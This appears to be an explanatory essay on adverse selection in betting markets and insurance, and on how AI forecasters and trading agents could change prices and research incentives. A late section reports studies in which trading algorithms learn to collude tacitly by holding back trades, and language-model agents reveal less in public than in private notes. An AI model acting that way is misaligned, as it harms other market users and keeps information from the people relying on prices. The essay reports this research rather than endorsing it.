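In betting and share markets, adverse selection appears as a gap between the prices at which a market maker buys and sells. A market maker is a trader who stands ready to do both and hopes to earn this gap, called the spread. In 1985 Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom worked out how wide the spread must be when some traders know more than the market maker.

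Take a contract that pays $1 if the local team wins an even match. A share *a* of traders have a private forecast that is right with probability *q*, and they buy or sell accordingly. The rest know nothing and are equally likely to buy or sell. If the team is going to win, the next trader buys with probability aq + (1 − a)/2. If it is going to lose, the next trader buys with probability a(1 − q) + (1 − a)/2. These two probabilities add up to 1, and a win and a loss are equally likely, so by Bayes' rule the chance of a win, given that somebody has just bought, is

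aq + (1 − a)/2 = ½ + a(q − ½).

For a contract that pays $1, a market maker breaks even by selling at ½ + a(q − ½) and buying at ½ − a(q − ½), where a is the share of traders who have the forecast and q is the probability that the forecast is right. The spread is therefore a(2q − 1). If a fifth of traders have the forecast, the spread is 4 cents when the forecast is right 60% of the time, 16 cents at 90% and 20 cents at 100%. Traders without the forecast lose half the spread per contract on average.

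The formula assumes that uninformed traders stay however much they lose. Suppose instead that 20 traders have the forecast and 80 don't, and that the 80 will leave if they lose too much. They trade for fun or protection, and the most each will give up per contract is evenly distributed from nothing to 25 cents. Whenever some of them leave, *a* rises and the spread widens, so more leave.

| Accuracy of the private forecast | Spread before anyone leaves | Uninformed traders who stay, out of 80 | Final spread |
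|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 cents | 73 | 4.3 cents |
| 80% | 12 cents | 54 | 16 cents |
| 89% | 15.6 cents | 32 | 30 cents |
| 90% | 16 cents | 0 | market closes |

The market closes when the forecast's accuracy rises from 89% to 90%. Once only forecasters remain, the market maker must charge 90 cents for a contract that the forecasters value at 90 cents, so they have no reason to trade either. The threshold depends on these invented tastes, but sudden collapses are common in such models because each departure raises the price for everyone who stays. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) describes a 1991 model by Hyun Song Shin in which a bookmaker withdraws once enough customers have inside information. Publishing the forecast would remove the spread, but it would also destroy the insurance value of the bet, which is known as the Hirshleifer effect.

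### What people do with a genetic test

Genetic tests provide unusually clear evidence because researchers can often tell who has the private forecast. Huntington's disease, for example, is a fatal brain disorder whose symptoms usually start between 30 and 50, and most patients eventually need years of care. A child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene that causes it. Since 1993, a test has been able to tell people for certain whether they carry the gene.

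In *Genetic Adverse Selection*, Oster, Shoulson and colleagues (2009) surveyed about 1,000 people roughly every nine months. Each participant had one affected parent and, on joining, had no symptoms and had not taken the test. About a tenth took it during the study. In the general population, 10% of people owned long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing, compared with 25% of the at-risk group and close to 50% of those who knew they carried the gene.

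The most reliable comparison is between people who tested positive and people who tested negative, since chance decides which children inherit the gene. Ownership was 30 percentage points higher among those who tested positive, and most of the rise came after the test. But only about a hundred people took the test, and Oster and colleagues had to infer the test results from later symptoms or survey answers.

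Huntington's affects about one person in 10,000, too few to matter much to an insurer. Oster and colleagues calculated what would happen if more people knew their risk with such certainty. In their model, a single insurer keeps selling to everybody until about 3% of customers know that they are high-risk. Above that share, it abruptly switches to selling only to them, at a price that reflects their risk. They estimated that the share at the time would have been no more than about 0.1%, even if everyone eligible for a relevant test had taken it.

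People also know things about their health that no test has told them. Hendren (2013), in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*, asked whether this explains why insurers reject some applicants instead of charging them a high price. Hendren studied long-term care, disability and life insurance, using surveys in which people estimated their own risks. In all three markets, the people insurers would reject had private information about their risk, and more of it than the people who could buy cover. This was enough to explain why insurers offered them no policy.

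Hendren measures the problem with an implicit tax, which is how much more than their own fair price a customer must pay to share a policy with everyone at least as risky. In the example with five customers, the one with a 30% chance of a loss would have to pay a price based on the 40% average for the three riskiest customers. The measure assumes that a customer pays only if no loss occurs, so it compares odds. The odds of a loss are 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 for the group and 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 for the customer, so the implicit tax is 56%.

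The usual summary figure is the lowest implicit tax that anyone in the bottom 80% of risks would face. Hendren found that this was 7–35% where insurers sold coverage and 43–83% where they refused to sell it. ThinkAdvisor (2012) reported an earlier draft's figures for rejected applicants, which were 42% for life insurance, 66% for disability and 82% for long-term care.

Most common diseases depend on a very large number of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, which researchers can now add up into a risk score. *Genetic prediction and adverse selection* (Azevedo, Beauchamp and Karlsson Linnér, 2024) estimates what such scores would do to critical illness insurance, which pays a lump sum when a customer gets a serious disease. It uses genetic data and medical records from the UK Biobank, which covers about 500,000 people. For customers who look alike to an insurer, with a risk within 25%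 of the average, it calculates the implicit tax if they could see their genetic scores and the insurer couldn't.

| What customers know about their genes | Several diseases, men | Several diseases, women | Prostate cancer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 9% | 6% |
| Today's score | 31% | 27% | 60% |
| Future score, low estimate | 54% | 46% | 87% |
| Future score, high estimate | 244% | 146% | 427% |

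By Hendren's measure, the broader policies would remain viable with today's scores but not with future ones. Azevedo and colleagues also modelled a market for heart disease cover using a smaller American survey. In that model, 30% of people buy cover with no genetic information, 21.4% buy it with today's scores, and nobody buys it with either version of the future scores.

These results are extrapolations. Critical illness insurance is growing and shows no sign of such trouble, because few people have a score. The projections for future scores assume that prediction will improve until it matches published estimates of how heritable each disease is, and nobody knows when that will happen. The main results also assume that every customer has a score and uses it rationally. If only 10% of customers have one, there is little adverse selection, however accurate the scores are. If half do, the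 low estimate for the broader policies falls just short of Hendren's danger range, and the high estimate falls inside it.

The harm depends on how much a forecast adds to what the other side already knows. Insurers can explain some of the variation in heart disease risk by asking about things like blood pressure and smoking. Today's genetic score adds only one percentage point to the share they can explain, and the implicit tax is 18%. The prostate cancer score adds eight points. So even very accurate AI should reduce adverse selection if it predicts illness from records that insurers can also read.

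### Rules against using predictions

Insurers could remove much of this problem by looking at the genetic results themselves, but many countries forbid it. Canada and France ban the practice. Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden generally do too, with exceptions for very large policies or certain disorders such as Huntington's. In the United States, a 2008 federal law applies to health insurers and employers but not to other kinds of insurance, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund. Some states have added their own bans.

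Nobody can buy insurance against genetic risk before birth, so if insurers price by genes, people born with bad genes bear the whole cost. A ban on this pricing spreads that cost over all customers, as long as enough low-risk people keep buying.

In Oster and colleagues' model, as long as few people know they are high-risk, consumers as a group are better off if insurers are banned from seeing test results. Past the 3% tipping point, the ban protects nobody, because high-risk customers already pay the full cost of their risk and low-risk customers can't buy at a reasonable price. Letting insurers see the results would then help low-risk customers and leave high-risk ones no worse off. Azevedo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for some groups of critical illness insurance customers.

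In the example with five customers, a ban leaves two of them insured. If the insurer can see everyone's risk, all five buy, at prices from $100 to $500. A law that made everyone buy at $300 would also cover all five, but the customer with a 10% chance would pay $300 for cover they value at $125. Governments that provide the insurance themselves or regulate competition between insurers also have to make somebody pay for other people's risk.

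### Who wins and loses on prediction markets

Kalshi's contracts fit Glosten and Milgrom's model well. Bartlett and O'Hara analysed 41.6 million Kalshi trades, comparing contracts about a single company or person, where a few people may know the answer, with contracts on matters such as inflation or share indices. Trades moved prices more in the first group, as the model predicts if more of the traders are informed.

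If 20% of traders knew the answer to a contract priced at 50 cents, market makers would need a 20-cent spread, or 10 cents on each side, to break even. The actual average was about 3 cents on each side, enough to break even only if no more than 6% of traders knew the answer. Even so, market makers earned 1.91 cents per contract in the single-name markets, compared with 0.82 cents in the others.

Most trades involve a "maker", who posts a price and waits, and a "taker", who accepts it. The money came from optimistic takers, who overpaid for YES contracts in single-name markets at every price level. Contracts priced in the forties paid out only 37% of the time, and the typical single-name market was overpriced by 4.5 cents. If a tenth of traders know the answer at a price of 50 cents, they cost makers 5 cents per contract on average. Makers earn 3 cents from the spread, so they break even if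 the other traders overpay by only about 2.2 cents.

One contract was a bet on whether the actor Mark Wahlberg would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. He didn't, and makers earned $1.18 million. Another was on whether anyone on Netflix's earnings call would say "Warner Bros". An executive said "Warner Brothers", and the price of YES jumped. Traders who had read the rules closely knew that this didn't count. Over 40 minutes they bought 210,000 NO contracts against 71,000 YES, and makers lost $85,407. An AI system could easily learn to check the rules this closely, and if it did so on every contract, makers would lose money to better-informed traders in more markets.

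A trader who knows that YES is overpriced could sell it in every market. Bartlett and O'Hara found that selling only YES would have earned $9.91 million, compared with $4.58 million for makers who took both sides. But the profit would have varied more than three times as much from market to market. The fifth of markets where selling only YES did worst all settled YES, often after informed buyers had arrived. These figures are for makers who hold their contracts until settlement, and they exclude fees.

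Ordinary users mostly lose. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) estimates that takers, the traders who accept posted prices, lost $583.5 million on Kalshi between July 2021 and May 2026, or under 2% of the $32 billion traded. Sport accounted for $371.6 million of the losses. The institute treats takers as ordinary users, but some are professionals, so ordinary users' losses could be larger or smaller. In a study cited by The American Prospect, takers lost 1.12% per trade on average and makers gained as much. Takers had come out ahead in Kalshi's early days, before institutional market makers arrived.

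On Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits across 588 million trades, according to *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026). The winners mostly posted prices, while the losers accepted them. Inside information probably doesn't explain the biggest winners. BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* reports that 68.8% of the same study's 2.4 million users lost money. In the 2026 midterm elections, the top 1% of accounts took 91% of the profits, roughly $23 million, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*.

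Such figures don't prove that skilled traders are exploiting everyone else. Brown (2026), in *Polymarket Losers Are Discovering an Age-Old Truth*, calls them accurate but meaningless, because most retail betting and derivatives markets look similar. In 2015, for example, 1.3% of daily fantasy sports players took 91% of the profits. Longshots also push up the number of losers, because someone who buys a single contract at a fair price of 5 cents loses 95% of the time. Actual buyers do worse. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, in *Makers and Takers*, found that Kalshi contracts under 10 cents win far less often than buyers need to break even.

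Winning isn't always a sign of skill either. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares traders in the 2024 presidential election by where they lived. In zip codes where less than 40% of voters chose Republicans, 33.7% of traders made a profit, compared with 50.6% in zip codes where more than 60% of voters chose Republicans. Profits were higher where the vote had shifted towards Trump since 2020, but not where voters had long been Republican. This suggests that the winners had bought more Trump contracts rather than forecast better.

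Prediction markets are less useful for hedging than for betting. Baird-Remba (2026), in *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket 'too thin' for institutional use*, reported that patchy trading in contracts on financial events lets individual trades move prices a lot. Bartlett and O'Hara note that several of the largest share-trading firms have stayed away, partly because they could not hedge the contracts they would hold. A furniture shop trying to cover $1 million of refunds could move the price against itself before it had bought enough contracts.

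### Keeping the winners out

Sportsbooks often limit or ban customers who win consistently, and Polymarket doesn't, according to Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows*. Limiting winners protects a bookmaker in the way that rejecting applicants protects an insurer. In the example with 20 forecasters and 80 other bettors, suppose the forecasts are right 90% of the time and the bookmaker cuts the forecasters' stakes to a tenth. The forecasters then bet $2 of every $82, and the break-even spread falls from 16 cents to 2, so the other 80 bettors get better odds.

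Bookmakers haven't always needed this protection. In Steven Levitt's 2004 study of American football betting, which Bartlett and O'Hara describe, the bookmaker's odds-makers forecast at least as well as any bettor. If customers can rent a better AI forecaster than the bookmaker's own, the bookmaker loses that advantage.

A sportsbook needs time to spot such customers from their results. A bettor whose forecasts are right 52% of the time is almost certain to be ahead after 10,000 bets at even odds, but after 100 bets about three in ten such bettors would still be behind. A sportsbook that waits for proof loses money in the meantime, and one that acts on suspicion will restrict some lucky amateurs. Bettors with good forecasts have a strong reason to move to exchanges, which charge fees on trades and don't lose when a customer wins. Ordinary users of an exchange trade against these bettors directly,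 or trade with market makers who have to set prices that cover their losses to them.

### Why people kept betting

The Roosevelt Institute reports that monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket grew from $1.8 billion in April 2025 to $24.2 billion in April 2026. If adverse selection were the only factor, growth should have slowed as professionals arrived. Some of this volume is professionals trading with each other, and a contract that changes hands ten times is counted ten times, so the number of people betting has probably grown less than the volume.

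Many people bet for fun, and a typical loss is small. Fortune (2026) reports more than $1.2 billion of trading on the Super Bowl and over $120 million on the Oscars. The Roosevelt Institute's figures imply an average loss of about 36 cents on a $20 bet. Some people lose much more. One Kalshi user whom Fortune interviewed started with a bet on a film's review score, moved on to baseball and lost over $2,000 in six months. The typical loser on Polymarket loses a few dollars, while a few thousand people account for most of the losses, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money, While Top 1% Claim 76.5% of Gains*.

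Trading seems to follow what people care about. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, found $2.7 billion of trading on the 2026 elections, compared with $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections, even though the platforms had grown enormously since 2024. Traders had already put roughly $3 billion into contracts on 2028. Presidential elections attract more interest than midterms, which is a likelier explanation for the drop than better forecasts.

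Growth has not made the bettors more careful either. In Kalshi's single-name markets, the mismatch between what takers bought and what happened was close to zero in 2023 and 2024. It then widened steadily until early 2026, while makers' profit stayed between one and three cents a contract. Bartlett and O'Hara attribute this to optimistic bettors arriving faster than traders willing to hold the other side.

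Insurance has no such supply of customers who buy for the thrill, so it can break down at a level of private information that a betting market would survive. Betting markets could also weaken if ordinary bettors asked a good AI forecaster before they bought. Many would stop overpaying for YES, and makers would have to widen their spreads to cover what they lose to better-informed traders. Nobody has yet measured whether this is happening.

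## Would traders still pay to find things out, and would prices still inform?

If ordinary bettors consulted a good AI forecaster and stopped overpaying, other traders would have less to gain from researching a contract. People who use the price as a forecast depend on that research.

### When private information leads to no trade

Suppose a grain trader privately learns, halfway through the growing season, that the crop is poor. Buying wheat futures looks like easy money, but somebody has to sell them, and a sensible seller will wonder what the buyer has heard. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, turned this suspicion into what economists call the no-trade theorem. It has four premises:

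- Every trader dislikes risk, or at least doesn't enjoy it.
- The traders have already made every deal that would help some of them without hurting others. Anyone who needed cash or insurance has arranged it.
- They agree about what any piece of news would mean. They may disagree about how likely a poor harvest is, but they agree on how likely a given report would be in a poor harvest and in a good one.
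- When they make a deal, everybody's willingness to make it is common knowledge. Each trader knows that the others accept, knows that the others know this, and so on without end.

If all four hold, private information can't produce a trade that anybody strictly prefers to doing nothing. If it could, the traders could have signed a contract before anyone had any news, agreeing to make that same trade if the same situation arose. That contract would have helped at least one of them and hurt nobody, but the second premise rules out any such contract. The third premise is needed because traders who read the same news differently could expect to gain by betting on the news itself.

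An example from the paper can be applied to a cup final. One of five things has happened at the training ground, and the table gives the joint probability of each event and each match result.

| News | Local team wins | Local team loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Ann can bet $1 on a win against Bob's $1 on a loss. The news is a number from 1 to 5. Ann can tell only whether it is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}, and Bob can tell only whether it is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. Suppose the news is 3. Ann knows it is 3 or 4, so she puts the chance of a win at 20/30, or 67%. Bob knows it is 2 or 3, so he puts the chance of a loss at 67%. Both therefore want to bet.

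Thinking one step ahead doesn't stop them from betting. Ann works out that Bob would accept if the news were 3 or 4, so she seems to learn nothing from his acceptance. But Ann would certainly refuse if the news were 5, since the team would then probably lose. If Bob's clue were "4 or 5", Ann's acceptance would therefore mean the news was 4, which favours a win, and Bob would refuse. So if Bob accepts, the news must be 3, where the odds are even. Bob can reach the same conclusion by starting from news 1. Anyone with the slightest dislike of risk then turns the bet down.

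In Hirshleifer's corn market, one person with a private forecast sold worthless claims at the old price. Milgrom and Stokey reject this outcome because everyone in that market owned the same amount of corn, so an offer to sell could only mean that the seller had learned something. They conclude that rational traders would adjust the price at once and the private forecast would earn nothing. They also show that price changes could reveal everyone's private information without any trade.

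Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that the theorem leaves out how information gets into the price and assumes that every trader can already calculate the right price.

In real markets the second premise fails every day. Savers sell shares to buy houses, airlines hedge against rising fuel prices, and the furniture shop wants to cover its refunds. Because these people trade for reasons other than private information, a market maker can't assume that a stranger knows more than he does, so he trades with everyone and charges a spread. The first premise fails whenever somebody bets for fun. The third fails when two people read the same injury report and draw opposite conclusions. The fourth fails because few people reason as far as Ann and Bob have to.

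AI forecasters would mostly make the third and fourth premises more realistic. People who consult similar models will tend to agree about what news means, and software can check why someone might want the other side of a bet. But a saver who needs cash will still sell. Markets that serve hedgers should therefore keep more of their trade than markets that depend on differences of opinion.

### Who pays for a horse race

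People who disagree can together spend more to find something out than the information is worth to society. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run. Its only benefit to society is identifying the fastest horse, which helps breeders and is worth $5. An owner who is sure of having the fastest horse expects to win $90 by betting on it, which isn't enough to pay for the race. But two such owners, each sure of their own horse, expect to win $180 between them, so they split the cost and hold the race.

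At least one owner is wrong. Their bets only move money between them, so the race leaves society $95 worse off. If both owners believed a public forecast that gave one horse a 70% chance, they would agree on fair odds, neither would expect to profit, and they would not hold the race. That would be a gain by Hirshleifer's calculation, which leaves out spectators' enjoyment.

The same reasoning applies to market research. Traders who disagree will spend money to prove themselves right, and Hirshleifer expected them to spend too much. So if AI forecasts lead traders to agree and they spend less on research, some of the money they save would have been wasted. That would require traders to trust the forecasts more than their own judgment, and the rapid growth of Kalshi and Polymarket suggests that many bettors don't.

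### What information is worth to a trader

Somebody still has to pay for the useful part of the research. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) argues that prices can't keep reflecting everything research could uncover, because nobody would then pay for research. Prices that reflected no research couldn't last either, because the first person to do some would profit. Samuelson's proof that traders can't predict price changes assumes that they have already used what they know, but if prices already reflected everything, traders would have no reason to learn it.

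Noisy prices solve this problem. Some people buy and sell for reasons unrelated to an asset's value, so a rising price might reflect good news or just a buyer with spare cash. In the model, a share pays u = θ + ε, where any trader can learn θ by paying c but none can learn ε. Traders who don't pay can still guess at θ from the price.

Suppose a trader expects to gain m on each share, and the gain has variance v. If *a* measures the trader's dislike of risk, the best holding is m/(av) shares, which is worth as much as a certain m²/(2av). Let V_P be the variance of the payoff for someone who sees only the price, and V_θ the smaller variance for someone who has learned θ. Given the price, the gain m that an informed trader will find is itself uncertain, with variance V_P − V_θ. Averaging over it (with exponential utility and normal distributions) makes learning θ worth

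(1/2a) × ln(V_P / V_θ).

Traders buy the information until its value falls to its cost, c, so in equilibrium V_P/V_θ = e^(2ac). The cost therefore determines how much less traders learn from the price than from research. If the price revealed θ completely, V_P and V_θ would be equal, so the information would be worth nothing and nobody would pay for it.

In the following example, *a* is 1, θ has variance 3, ε has variance 1, and the number of shares available to traders varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2.

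| Cost of learning θ | Traders who pay | Share of θ's variance that the price reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 or more | none | 0% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 43% |
| 0.10 | 41% | 93% |
| 0.05 | 61% | 96% |
| 0.019 or less | all | 99% |

Doubling the noise doubles the number of traders who pay, as long as some still don't, and leaves the last column unchanged. In this model, a crowd of uninformed bettors doesn't make prices less informative, because their losses pay for more research.

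If AI cuts the cost of research towards zero, more people pay for it and the price reveals almost all of θ, the part of the return that research can uncover. But Grossman and Stiglitz also found that there is little trade when nearly everyone is informed, because people with the same information have little reason to trade with each other. Even free research would not reveal ε, the rest of the return.

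It is unsettled whether governments should encourage cheaper information. Pavan, Sundaresan and Vives (2026) note that proposals range from subsidising research to taxing trades, and that economists have barely studied how either would affect people's welfare.

### Better analysis, fewer new facts

In the model, traders can learn only one thing, at one price. Real research involves both collecting unpublished facts and interpreting published ones, and AI has made the interpretation much cheaper. In *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, Shimao (2026) studies how this change affects prices.

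One investor might visit a supplier and find unexpectedly strong orders, while another uses AI to spot a pattern in public reports. Both might buy the same share, but only the first adds a fact that wasn't already public. In Shimao's model, everyone sees the same public record and also has their own private clue, and a better AI system extracts more information from the public record.

How much an investor trades on a clue depends on β/(γv), where β is how much the clue changes the forecast, v is the remaining uncertainty and γ is the investor's dislike of risk. Better public analysis lowers β, because the investor has already guessed much of what the clue would reveal. It also lowers v, which encourages bigger trades. Shimao proves that the first effect is larger when the clue and the payoff concern the same underlying quantity, so investors trade less on the clue.

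In one of Shimao's calculations, the best forecast puts a weight of 0.67 on a private clue when there is no useful public data, and 0.24 when there are twelve useful public observations. If the payoff also has an unpredictable part with variance 1, the investor's trade per unit of clue falls by about 57%, which is less than the drop in the weight because the public data also makes the investor more confident.

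In Shimao's model, investors get their clues for free. If they had to buy them, we could use Grossman and Stiglitz's formula to calculate what a clue was worth. In the same example, that value falls by 92%, from 0.204 to 0.017, before allowing for what the price reveals. An investor who would have paid to visit the supplier may then decide not to, and prices would not reflect what the visit would have uncovered. This is an extrapolation that combines the two models.

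The result can reverse when public data and private clues concern different things. If AI analysis removes uncertainty about exchange rates, a trader with a private clue about a factory fire can trade on it with more confidence.

Shimao calculated a market equilibrium before and after advanced AI arrived. The precision of the new information in prices fell from 2.47 to 2.26 when investors first used the better systems, and to 2.07 once everyone had retrained their systems on the changed prices, a total fall of 16%. In one example, much of the extra loss from retraining came from investors who had never upgraded, because their old systems had learned from prices that other people's AI had altered.

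Prices can become more useful to some people even as they become less useful to others. When a sophisticated system trades on its analysis of public information, the price reflects part of that analysis, so people with weaker systems can learn from it. In another calculated market, when such systems were widely adopted, the price added about 13% less to an advanced analysis of public information, while a less capable observer learned about 36% more from the price.

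The reward for buying better AI also falls when competitors' systems have already put the same analysis into the price. Shimao calculates this reward by applying the 1980 model's formula for the value of information to whatever the extra computing reveals beyond the price and the investor's own clue.

Shimao then built markets in which small neural networks learned to forecast and trade. Just over half of the investors could use a network with either 200 or 4,260 adjustable parameters, and the rest relied on the price and their own clues. After six rounds of retraining, the larger network's benefit to a newcomer too small to affect the price was 0.0213 when no other investor had one and 0.0119, or 44% lower, when every investor who could use one did. The upgrade was still worth having if it cost little enough.

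These simulations used only three training runs at each level of adoption, and the networks were still changing after twelve rounds. The direction was the same in all three runs, but the 44% figure is specific to this artificial market.

| What Shimao measured | Result | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| New private information in prices | down 16% | calculated equilibrium |
| What the price adds to advanced analysis | down 13% | calculated equilibrium |
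| What a less capable observer learns from the price | up 36% | calculated equilibrium |
| Help the price gives a large network in forecasting dividends | down 6.8% | simulated neural market |
| Help the price gives a small network | up 12.4% | simulated neural market |
| Benefit of upgrading | down 56% | calculated equilibrium |
| Benefit of upgrading | down 44% | simulated neural market |
| Cut in earnings forecast error from current market data | 0.60% for a simple model, 0.14% for a richer one | American market data |
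| Response to a private research note | 6% smaller in the newer language model | real company accounts, invented note |

The market data come from 58,807 forecasts for American companies between 2018 and 2025. Two statistical models predicted how far each company's next earnings would differ from analysts' expectations. The simple model used 14 figures, and the richer one used 54 and could find more complicated patterns. Shimao then added the company's current share price, market value and latest monthly return to both models. The simple model's squared error fell about four times as much as the richer model's, and it fell by more in seven of the eight years.

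This fits the idea that prices are most useful to people who have done the least analysis. The effects are tiny, though, because even the richer model's squared error was only about 3% lower than the simple model's. The data don't record which investors used AI, so they can't show that AI adoption has changed prices. Nobody has yet observed the fall in new information outside a theoretical model.

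Share prices also moved less in response to earnings that the richer model had predicted. For each point of surprise on a standard scale, they moved by about 0.43% if the model had not predicted it and 0.12% if extra analysis of public records had. Investors may have priced in the predictable part beforehand, or it may have mattered less to the company's value. Shimao looked for a gradual price movement before the announcements, which would have supported the first explanation, and found none.

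In the language-model test, Shimao asked GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol to forecast earnings for 50 anonymous cases. Each prompt included an invented research note that predicted either a bad or a good surprise, and Shimao measured how far the forecast moved between the two. When the models also had the company's past share returns, a one-point change in the note moved GPT-5.2's forecast by 0.75 points and GPT-6.1 Sol's by 0.71. GPT-6.1 Sol's forecast moved less in 42 of the 50 cases.

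That is weak evidence for the mechanism. Both models relied on the note more, not less, when they had the share returns. In an earlier check on 20 cases, most of the gap between the models remained after another company's returns were swapped in, so the newer model was probably not learning much about the particular company from its returns. The result still shows that two models can weigh the same private clue differently, which would matter if they traded on it.

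Similar models also make similar mistakes. If a hundred forecasters make unrelated errors of equal size, their average has a hundredth of the error variance of any one of them. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.5, the average has just over half the variance, and adding more forecasters can't bring it below half. A market where everyone rents the same few models may therefore have few independent opinions, even if it has many traders.

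### Next quarter or next decade

Most evidence on AI and share prices concerns the near future. Lopez-Lira and Tang's early work showed that GPT-4 could predict how share prices would react to news headlines, and that larger models did better. That ability is only weak evidence that a model can predict what a company will earn in ten years.

Easier access to short-term data can make long-term forecasts worse. *Does Alternative Data Improve Financial Forecasting?* (Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard, 2024) found that share analysts with more exposure to social media data made more informative short-term forecasts and less informative long-term ones. The paper attributes this to analysts shifting their limited time toward forecasts for which data have become easier to get. AI could ease that time limit, but it will still have far more data to learn from about next quarter than about the next decade.

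Shimao's earnings data show that an edge can fade quickly. When each company is compared with its own past, the extra surprise that the richer model predicted had almost no relation to the surprise two announcements later, and by the fourth announcement the relation was negative. Differences between companies are more lasting, and they stayed predictable for longer.

Companies and lenders use the long-run information in prices to decide what to build. Bai, Philippon and Savov, in *Have Financial Markets Become More Informative?* (2016), found that since 1960 the share prices of large American companies had become better at predicting profits three to five years ahead. Information costs fell over the period studied, which ended before language models.

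### When the traders are AI agents

Brokers are starting to let software trade for ordinary customers. In May 2026 Robinhood, a large American trading platform, announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts. If agents do much of the trading, whether prices are informative will depend partly on whether agents can infer what other traders know from those traders' actions.

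*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) used 1,772 small prediction markets to test whether final prices would reach the contracts' true values. Three language-model agents each received private signals about a company, and together the signals determined whether a contract would pay $1. The agents took turns trading with an automated market maker, which moved the price after every trade.

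In the two easier designs, the median market put the probability of the right answer at almost 100%. The figure was 73% in a harder design and 50%, the same as a coin flip, in the hardest. Letting the agents talk, giving them more rounds, or telling them to plan ahead made no clear difference.

In the hardest design, each agent sees the other two agents' signals but not its own, and the contract pays only if exactly two of the three are Yes. All three are in fact Yes, so the contract is worth nothing. The first agent sees two Yeses, doesn't know whether its own signal is a third, and sets the price at 50 cents. If it had seen two Noes, it would have set the price at zero, so the others can conclude that at least one of the second and third signals is Yes. The second agent also sees two Yeses and leaves the price alone. If the third signal had been No, the second agent would have known that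 its own was Yes and pushed the price to $1. So the third agent should infer from the unchanged price that its own signal is Yes, and sell.

Ann and Bob needed the same kind of reasoning to avoid their bet. People in laboratory experiments usually manage no more than two steps of it, and the agents stopped at about the same point. In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier designs but not in the hardest, where prices had strongly favored the wrong outcome and now tended to stay near 50 cents. That still helps anyone relying on the price, because a price near 50 cents doesn't mislead them. More capable models have come out since, so the limit may already be higher.

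More capable agents earned more, and every agent earned less when the rest of its group was more capable. This resembles the shrinking benefit of an upgrade in Shimao's markets, though this experiment used language models and a different kind of market. Outside the laboratory, AI still seems profitable. Galanis cites research by Sheng and colleagues (2026), which found that hedge funds using generative AI earned abnormal returns 2–4% a year higher than funds that didn't.

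Prices in human markets don't reflect everything traders know either. Galanis describes a study by Page and Siemroth of 664 experimental markets, in which prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of traders' private information. Even if AI makes public information easier to interpret, getting private information into prices will remain difficult.

### Algorithms that learn not to compete

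Traders can also hold back from trading on what they know. Suppose ten traders all learn that a share is worth $10 more than its price, and each share they buy raises the price by one cent. If they compete, each buys about 91 shares, the price rises by $9.09, and each makes about $83. If each buys only 50, the price rises by $5 and each makes $250. Holding back earns them about three times as much, but the price then reflects only half of what they know.

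Cooperation is difficult because each trader can gain at first by cheating. If the other nine buy 50 each, the tenth does best to buy 275 and makes $756. But if the others respond by competing, the cheat makes about $167 less in every later round than it would have by cooperating, and after four of those rounds it has lost more than it gained. A group that watches the price for cheating and punishes it can therefore keep its trades small.

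Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that algorithms can learn to do this without any agreement, communication or intent. According to Yang's (2025) slides on the paper, the algorithms play a standard trading game repeatedly and learn through Q-learning, a form of trial and error that keeps a running score for each action.

Algorithms can collude through punishment triggered by price movements, as in the example. According to Fair Observer, they can also reach collusive profits by acquiring the same learning biases. A Q-learner that happens to lose money on a bold trade may give that trade a low score and rarely try it again, so it never learns that bold trades are profitable on average. If every algorithm learns to avoid bold trades in this way, they all make collusive profits without punishing one another. Firms that buy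 similar systems should be more exposed to this than firms that build their own.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper says there isn't one. This objection to the word is reasonable, and it matters in court, where a regulator may have to prove that people agreed to something. It matters less for price informativeness because, in the example with ten traders, the price reveals half of what they know whether they conspired or learned to be cautious.

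It is unclear whether the result would hold outside a simulation, where traders come and go and use different systems. Language-model agents may be worse than Q-learners at colluding to withhold information. Galanis found that agents nearly always wrote much less in public than in their private notes, but they revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9 even when the market had nine rounds, as if each of those were the last. Agents that can't keep track of when a game ends would struggle to maintain a deal that depends on punishing cheating later. More capable agents could do better, in which case the progress that helps them read prices would also help them keep information out of prices.

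## Do spectators stay away when the favourite is clear?

People trade less when they have nothing left to disagree about, and sports leagues have long worried that, similarly, fewer people watch a contest when its result is more certain. Economists call this idea about spectators the outcome-uncertainty hypothesis and usually credit it to Rottenberg's *The Baseball Players' Labor Market* (1956). North American leagues use it to defend rules that spread money and talent across teams, such as the National Football League's cap on players' pay.

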